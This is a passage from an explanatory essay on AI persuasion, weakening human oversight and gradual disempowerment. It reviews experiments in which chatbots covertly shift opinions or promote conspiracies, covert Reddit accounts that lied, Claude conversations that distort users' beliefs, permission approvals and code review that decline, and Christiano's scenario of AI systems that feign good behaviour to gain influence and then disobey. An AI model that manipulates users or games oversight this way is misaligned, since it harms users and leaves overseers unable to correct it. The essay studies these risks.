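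A side experiment suggests slower fading. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 (60%) remained three weeks later, equivalent to about 84% remaining each week. If the effect kept fading at that rate and each weekly conversation added as much as the first, the total would eventually reach about six times the effect of one conversation. Later conversations would probably add less, and nobody has tested such a schedule.

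Velez and colleagues found no sign in their weekly surveys that the effect grew, but those surveys could easily have missed it. An effect that grew steadily to 0.034 over eight weeks would rise by about 0.004 per week, and the margin of error on each weekly estimate was nearly ten times that. At that pace, the effect would reach 0.22 after a year, still less than the effect of one open conversation.

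They also found that users whose earlier chats offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded. This is again only weak evidence against accumulation. If every conversation had counted equally, the top third of users would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

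The experiment also covered only one topic, on which the researchers expected people to change their minds fairly easily. They think the effect would be smaller in a prominent election or on a more divisive issue. But the effect could also be larger outside the study, because participants knew they were being studied, had used the chatbot for only a month beforehand, and talked to models not specially trained to persuade. The experiment didn't test emotional reliance on a chatbot. Users who trusted the platform moved somewhat more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

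### What one point means in a close vote

Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The covert campaign changed 1 vote in 100 in the intended direction, and the open conversation changed 21 in 100. The uncertainty range for the covert campaign runs from 1.6 votes per 100 in the opposite direction to 3.7 in the intended direction, so its true effect may be zero.

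Suppose a million people vote and 300,000 of them use the same chatbot. If it persuades 1% of those users to switch from the leading side to the other, 3,000 votes move. Each one subtracts a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the gap changes by 6,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. That would reverse a result of 50.2% to 49.8%, where the gap is 4,000 votes, but not one of 51% to 49%.

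Some votes are much closer. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Reversing that result would have required 269 people, or 1% of about 27,000, to switch their votes. An effect too small to matter in most elections could therefore decide a close one, as Velez and colleagues also argue. But whoever ran the campaign would have to choose a side and reach enough people before knowing whether the result would be close.

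No single conversation would decide the outcome. If 3,000 votes changed and 2,001 were enough to reverse the result, stopping any one conversation would have left the outcome the same.

### A rule on messages that does help

A check on individual messages can help when the influence depends on falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants' average belief in their chosen theory started around the middle of a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory.

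Without instructions to be accurate, OpenAI's standard GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. In another group, where the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, arguing for the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. The share of clearly false claims in the arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

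Part of the improvement came from the about 15% of conversations under the accuracy rule in which the model failed to argue for the theory, as the researchers had asked it to. In many of these, it began to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect.

A chatbot required to make only accurate claims could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A checkpoint that verified each claim would catch fabricated evidence but miss much of the remaining deception. A monitor that read the whole conversation might do better if it also had access to the facts the chatbot left out.

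When the researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, at least for well-known conspiracy theories.

Correcting the false claims soon afterwards also worked. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, a second, corrective conversation lowered belief below its starting level. But someone has to know a correction is needed, and people who had heard the case for a conspiracy rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger than did people who had heard the case against.

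### When users hand over the decision

In the experiments, the researchers chose which opinion the chatbot should change, whereas in ordinary use people often ask the chatbot to make a decision for them. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for harmful cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI classifier rated how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where the risk was at least moderate, it also checked for signs that this had happened, such as expressions of regret. The first column of figures comes from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the second is converted from the percentages in the paper.

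| Effect on the user | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Judgements at odds with the user's values | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions at odds with the user's values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last row is possible because the signs could also appear in conversations with only moderate risk. Signs of severe dependence, such as a user saying they couldn't get through the day without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

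These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

In one pattern, users asked Claude to write their romantic messages, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users sent the messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The risk came from handing over a whole relationship, since drafting a single text message is harmless and often welcome.

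User feedback is an unreliable way to detect these harms. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Anthropic's summary emphasises that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for these answers and usually accept them with little resistance. It also says the company's safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

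The study has a similar limitation, because it looked at conversations one at a time and could not follow people from week to week. A user who became dependent over 50 short chats might not appear in the figures. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same people would have taken worse advice from a friend or a web forum. Among conversations that users rated, the share that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who gave ratings could explain the rise.

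### Have the effects appeared in the world?

Sceptics accept the experiments but doubt that they predict much about real campaigns. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Researchers pay participants to read what the chatbot writes, while a campaign has to compete with everything else on a voter's phone. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods, a saving too small to transform politics.

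*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. Yet Republicans did badly, and polls in important races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and a larger swing the other way could hide a one-point gain from the advertisements. Advertisements also differ from the conversations in the experiments.

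Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more useful. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot, and that 10–20% of those stayed in contact for an hour or more. At that rate, texting a million voters would bring 17,000 replies. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one in the basic income experiment, only about 3,600 of the million votes would change, or 0.36%. The real number would probably be much lower, since many replies are brief and people who answer political messages may already have firm opinions, but it could still matter in a very close race.

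Foreign propaganda has also had trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some of the operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because they were getting no other replies.

Linch largely agrees that real-world effects look small and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at influencing people, but thinks experiments may underestimate the models because researchers have to behave ethically. In a covert study by Zurich researchers, GPT-4o posted on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Its accounts changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's users. OpenAI had people rate the same model's written arguments, which reached only about the 78th percentile. The covert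 accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. But the two percentiles measure different things, so the gap doesn't show how much lying helped. The forum's users had also asked for opposing arguments, so the accounts didn't have to compete for their attention.

Another reply is that present results may not last. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) accepts that AI influence is within the human range today but expects that it could soon go well beyond that range. This is a forecast, and greater persuasive skill would not by itself make people listen.

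The sceptics' argument about attention is weaker for a chatbot that people already consult every day, and Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media. But the basic income experiment used such a chatbot and still found only a tiny effect, because most people were talking about something else. The argument applies least when the user raises the subject and wants an answer, as in the conversations about relationships. The evidence for harm is stronger in those conversations, though it comes from signs in transcripts rather than an experiment.

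An average effect across thousands of people is also a poor guide to whether an AI could influence one important person. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI could target a decision-maker's close allies, constituents and social media as well as the decision-maker. None of these experiments tested that approach. Such influence would also be hard to detect by measuring outcomes, because a single minister who changes their mind after months of plausible advice has no comparison group.

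## Slow changes inside organisations

An organisation can become unsafe without anyone trying to influence it. People depart slightly from a standard for a reason that makes sense at the time, nothing goes wrong, and the next decision starts from the new practice. Checkpoints can weaken in the same way, because people decide what to check, how carefully, and when to skip it.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

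The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records of the decisions behind the launch. In a 1996 book she described the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to see as normal what they would once have treated as a warning.

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's official inquiry, *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

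In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and in a 1978 memo he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". NASA kept the basic design but used larger rings and thicker shims. In 1980 it classified the joint as having a backup seal, although engineers could not confirm that the backup would work once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum.

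On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary ring. Nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, but the shuttle kept flying. A cold-weather launch in January 1985 eroded the rings again. The rings held, and according to Astronomy magazine, managers assumed they would hold the next time. Engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last launch, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

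At each review, officials compared the latest damage with damage they had already accepted, rather than with the original design. If each review raises the limit on acceptable damage by 10%, the limit more than doubles after eight reviews (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The actual damage did not grow this steadily. The damage from the second flight was the worst found on a primary ring in that type of joint, and it may have made later damage look mild.

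The launch was a decisive action, and NASA had a review meant to stop unsafe launches. The reviewers approved the launch because their standard for safety had loosened.

### Why this differs from a reckless decision

Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had not recklessly taken a risk they considered unacceptable. She told Astronomy that they were as surprised as everyone else "because they thought it was safe to fly". If she is right, replacing them would have done little good, since their successors would have inherited the same idea of an acceptable ring.

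The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 seems to support Vaughan's theory. Foam had often broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept that as well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found "echoes" of Challenger. But Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the board's report, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so it does not independently confirm her theory.

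The Rogers Commission was less forgiving. It found that NASA minimised the joint problems in briefings to management, and it found no reply to Ray's memos. Some of the people who approved flights therefore knew less than the engineers did. To that extent, missing evidence caused the failure, and a better-informed review might have stopped the flights.

### Pressure from cost and workload

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in 1997 why practice tends to move towards danger even when nobody wants it to. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the work is more than people can bear beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third.

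Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers find easier methods to avoid too much work. Both pressures push practice towards the safety limit. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they usually can't see the safety limit until somebody crosses it. A safety campaign pushes practice back from the limit, but its effect fades if the other pressures continue.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer, described a related process, which he called practical drift, after two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. In practical drift, local practice slowly moves away from written procedure because the local version suits the work better. The orders said that fighters should sweep the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered, but the helicopters had long been going in early. They also kept using an identification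 code that the fighter pilots did not expect inside the zone. These habits caused no disaster until the fighters met the helicopters and each side relied on the other to follow the rules.

At NASA, reviewers formally approved each departure from the original standard. In Iraq, the procedures stayed the same on paper, but people stopped following them. A checkpoint on an AI agent can fail in either way. Reviewers may approve requests with less and less care, or they may set the software to run without their approval.

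### The hindsight objection

Gradual drift from the rules may seem a better explanation for accidents than it is. After an accident, investigators can always find a series of small departures that led to it, but organisations that never have an accident may depart from their rules just as often without anyone writing about it. Some departures also improve on a bad rule. Knowing the outcome can affect judgement too. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more likely than did people who didn't know.

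Records from before the accident partly answer this objection, since they show that Ray identified the weak joint from test results in 1977. A full answer would also require counting the equally firm warnings about other parts that never failed.

Some of the faulty reasoning was also visible before the 25th flight. Managers could point to 24 shuttle flights without a loss, but this was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38%.

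### When approval becomes a habit

Users of Claude Code can approve the agent's actions one at a time or turn on full auto-approval, which lets it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows each user message) compared with 5% for new users.

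Anthropic describes the gradual change as "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that part of the shift may be people changing a default they never liked, which at that time was for Claude Code to ask about every action.

The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent but step in only when something looks wrong. That could be a better use of their attention. The percentages could also overstate how much oversight there is, because the longest turns were growing. If an average turn went from 10 actions to 20 while interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns, users would go from interrupting once every 200 actions to once every 222. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

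Interrupting an agent helps only if the user sees the problem in time. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, too fast for someone who was not already watching that step to stop it.

Anthropic's figures from August 2026 suggest that approval prompts protected users poorly. Users rejected 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any code.

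The low rejection rate alone does not prove that people were careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of requests. Plans are different because a user can reject a sensible plan simply to do the job another way.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught only 6 that the classifier missed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

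The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Some of the decline could also come from differences between people who had long sessions and people who had short ones. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But these problems can't easily account for a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

Replacing human approval with the classifier is probably an improvement for single dangerous commands, but the benefit is less clear for harms that build up over many permitted steps. A person who has read every command may notice that the work as a whole is going wrong, although someone who clicks "yes" without reading will not. Reviewing plans keeps people involved where they do seem to exercise judgement, but a plan cannot show them what the agent later does.

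### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Most of the recent controlled evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known correct one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then answer them again after seeing an AI's answers with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

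Most of the harm occurred when a wrong answer looked well supported. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. At those rates, a reviewer who always started with the right answer would let through 8 of 100 AI errors when no citation seemed to support them, and 65 of 100 when at least one did. Human checks may therefore be weakest against errors that come with a good explanation, although the numbers of cases are small and the physicians may have been less sure of themselves on questions where the citations looked convincing.

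Training people to be sceptical does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 14 points lower on diagnostic accuracy than those whose recommendations were all correct. This difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showed half of its 72 physicians the system's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three other AI models. They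 scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

Other experiments give very different rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment with a much stronger effect. The first ten suggestions shown to its 27 radiologists were all correct. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Like NASA's managers, the radiologists had relied on a run of good results that was weak evidence about the next case.

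### Whether people lose the skill to check

Losing the understanding needed to review an AI's work is harder to reverse than trusting the AI too much, because a reviewer can start paying attention again but cannot quickly relearn the work. Experiments have mostly tested whether people learn a new skill while using AI, not whether they lose an old one.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the widest gap was on debugging, which people need to find faults in an agent's code.

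Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Average scores ranged from 24% to 39% in three patterns of use, which included handing over the whole task. They ranged from 65% to 86% in three others, in which people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may exist because better learners asked better questions.

Studies in education have found both harm and benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but worsened later work without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI access while studying did better on a later test that forbade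 it. AI increased what students gained from the study session by about a quarter, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. However, students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules during the first test.

A Polish study of colonoscopy, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured a skill that doctors already had. Detection rates in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors had begun using AI. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop.

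Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They reported the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
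| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. However, their margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that recent experiments do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill, which seems right. But the experiments do make it plausible that new programmers who hand their work to AI will be worse at checking it later. Some companies now have a great deal of AI-written code to check. Anthropic, for example, has stated that Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into the company's own software. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its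 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, and found both hope and concern about how their work was changing. Surveys and interviews can reveal such concerns, but measuring skill would require testing people without AI.

### Twice as much code and less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a company can rely heavily on AI without an obvious fall in quality. It covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

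| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output roughly doubled. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest came from AI. The changes did not get smaller, so developers were not just splitting their work to meet the target. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly. In the two weeks after a change written with AI, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

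This is evidence against the fear that quality would collapse once people reviewed less. Automated reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people used to catch, and some of the human reviews may have added little.

But a revert happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best repair. There is no revert if a team writes a new fix instead, if nobody has found a security hole, or if code works today but nobody will understand it when it needs changing next year. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which does not rule out a slow one.

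The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes stays steady. The company's total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so at a constant revert rate it would have had 3.1 times as many reverts. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times as AI use grew, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. The data do not show whether the extra fixes repaired old problems or new ones.

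The change in code review closely fits Rasmussen's picture. The company pushed for more output, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Each quick approval may have been sensible, since the code was usually fine and other work was waiting. No reviewer decided that the company should examine its code less carefully, though managers did make some of the change openly by sending more code through automated review and approval.

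*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review of public code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with visible AI use and by 54% on other changes. Larger changes could account for part of the fall, because a reviewer who makes the same number of comments on twice as much code halves the rate. The decline in both groups suggests that reviewers were short of time for all changes, though some changes in the second group may have involved AI use that left no trace.

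Comment counts and revert rates do not show whether the remaining reviewers would notice a serious fault. Anthropic measured this for permission prompts by planting dangerous commands, but He and colleagues had no comparable test of code review.

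## Gradual loss of human influence across society

The software company that cut back on human code review could still be corrected. Its managers could hire more reviewers, its customers could leave, or a regulator could step in. A larger worry is that as AI replaces people step by step, they might lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together, without any takeover event, until nobody is in a position to correct the drift. Researchers call this hypothesis gradual disempowerment.

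*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they have no realistic way to get it back. A large and prosperous population could meet both. Handing over decisions is not enough on its own, because people routinely leave decisions to doctors, pilots and civil servants while keeping the ability to change the rules or choose someone else.

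### Christiano's two endings

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is an influential early version of the idea. It describes two ways things could go wrong, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

Humans gradually lose influence because AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well. It can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result shows up quickly. But Bob can't use trial and error to learn whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. As AI improves, the gap widens between how well it achieves easily measured goals and how well it achieves others.

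A police force that wants less crime might measure reported crime and use an AI system to lower the number. At first the system may do this by improving patrols. Later, hiding failures and discouraging complaints may work better. People notice and choose a better measure, and this helps for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it, so they also leave the repairs to trial and error, again with a measurable target.

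In Christiano's scenario, people are getting richer, and well-informed observers can disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. Some states may slow their adoption of AI, but they fall behind economically and militarily. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that the world has gone badly wrong.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training might not remove these systems, because behaving well is a good way for them to gain influence. They remain useful until society has become unable to recover from many automated systems failing together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack starts a chain of failures. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that the machines do not carry it out.

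A checkpoint could help in parts of both stories. A checker should block an automated company from disappearing with its customers' money, and a police system from deleting a complaint. A checkpoint would have more difficulty with the long period when the systems mostly do what people ask and people rely on them more each year.

Carl Shulman, commenting under the post, doubted that this period would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what they want, would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage. If they could no longer undo it, they would soon lose almost all control, including control of armed force. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it held the last chances to change course. He also thought people would most likely solve the problem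 well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Damage that builds up until a trigger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides such risks from AI into two kinds. A decisive risk is the risk of a catastrophe caused by an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller disruptions will weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

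Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, in which convincing fakes have made it almost impossible to agree on facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have disappeared, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. None of these problems would end civilisation by itself, but each makes the others harder to fix. For example, a government that nobody believes will struggle to calm a financial panic.

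The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and riots follow. Rumours spread faster than official information, countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Society can lose resilience for years without visible signs. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, compares this with a financial crisis. Decades of deregulation let banks hold less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. Suppose ten banks each hold $10 million in spare cash, and one of them suddenly needs $30 million. The banks have $100 million in total, so the others can rescue it. If each cuts its reserve to $4 million, the total of $40 million is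 still enough and the cut looks harmless. If each holds only $2.9 million, the total is $29 million and the bank fails. Central banks now look for such weakness with stress tests, which calculate what a sudden shock would do. Vredenburgh thinks researchers need similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

One objection is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how a crisis can spread, but not that it would be permanent, and economies and supply chains recovered from it. The claim that a collapse would be irreversible is therefore the weakest part of the scenario.

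### Is the trigger a decisive action?

The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes the harm look partly decisive. If AI agents carried out the attack, a checkpoint should have blocked it, which would have prevented the collapse that day.

But the attack caused the collapse only because society was already weak. A more resilient society would have repaired its grids and carried on, and in the weakened one, a different shock could have had the same effect. Suppose a strong society would collapse only under a shock that comes once every 1,000 years, while the weakened one would collapse under a shock that comes every 10 years. A defence that stops nine in ten of these shocks would lengthen the average wait to 100 years, but society would still face ten times its original risk. Checkpoints on AI agents would also not prevent a collapse triggered by an earthquake or a bank failure.

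### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence across society without a trigger or an AI that seeks power. The argument has five steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures have needed people's participation, and this need has kept them serving people's interests.
2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, so the need will disappear.
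3. Companies and governments that keep people in those roles will lose out to those that don't.
4. Losses in the economy, the state and culture will reinforce each other.
5. Human influence could therefore shrink until people can no longer restore it.

Premise 1 has a strong and a weak form. Kulveit and colleagues state the strong form when they write that institutions have reliably served human interests "only because" they needed human participation. One difficulty for this view is that states spend heavily on pensioners, who will never work again. A defender could answer that pensioners vote, and that their children work and pay taxes. The weak form, that institutions have served people partly because they needed them, is much easier to accept. But it leaves open how much laws, elections and ordinary concern for others would protect people once institutions no longer needed them.

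Economists disagree about premise 2 mainly because they don't know how far automation will go. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, if automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever, but wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can perform and machines reach it.

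People might lose influence over their work before they lose the work itself. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, expect people to compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. These teams may win because they are faster, even if their results reflect the team members' values less well than unaided work would. Important work could then drift away from what people value while people still nominally do it.

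### How a state could stop depending on its workers

Taxes are the clearest example of how losses of human influence reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

1. A state collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from wages and $30 billion from company profits. A general strike would threaten 70% of its income.
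2. Companies replace many of their workers with AI because it is cheaper. Revenue from wages halves to $35 billion, while revenue from profits rises to $105 billion.
3. The state now collects $140 billion, but a general strike would threaten only 25% of it. If the AI companies moved abroad, the state could lose up to 75%.
4. The companies ask for quick permits for data centres and weaker job protection. Ministers have a stronger reason than before to agree, and companies replace more workers.
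5. Training people for work used to pay for itself partly through higher taxes. Now it is mostly a cost, so it is an easy target for cuts.
6. The companies spend some of their extra profit on lobbying and on advertisements in favour of automation. The next round begins with wages providing an even smaller share of revenue.

Nobody has lost the right to vote, and the state is $40 billion a year richer. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that growth from AI could enlarge the tax base and pay for better schools, health care and infrastructure without higher tax rates. A government probably could afford this, but the loop is about whether it would still have to spend the money on its citizens.

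*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. But most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are much better off than that. Those two countries are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because their people can live comfortably while having little say in government.

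Norway is a counterexample because it has both large oil revenues and a strong democracy. It was already democratic when it found oil, which suggests that early institutions matter. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and defend the country, so it doesn't show what would happen if that need disappeared.

The paper on token taxes proposes that governments tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could pay for support when wages fall. But it would also make the state more dependent on AI for its income, so it would prevent that loss of incentive only if the law gave citizens a secure claim to the money.

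### Would voters and owners keep control?

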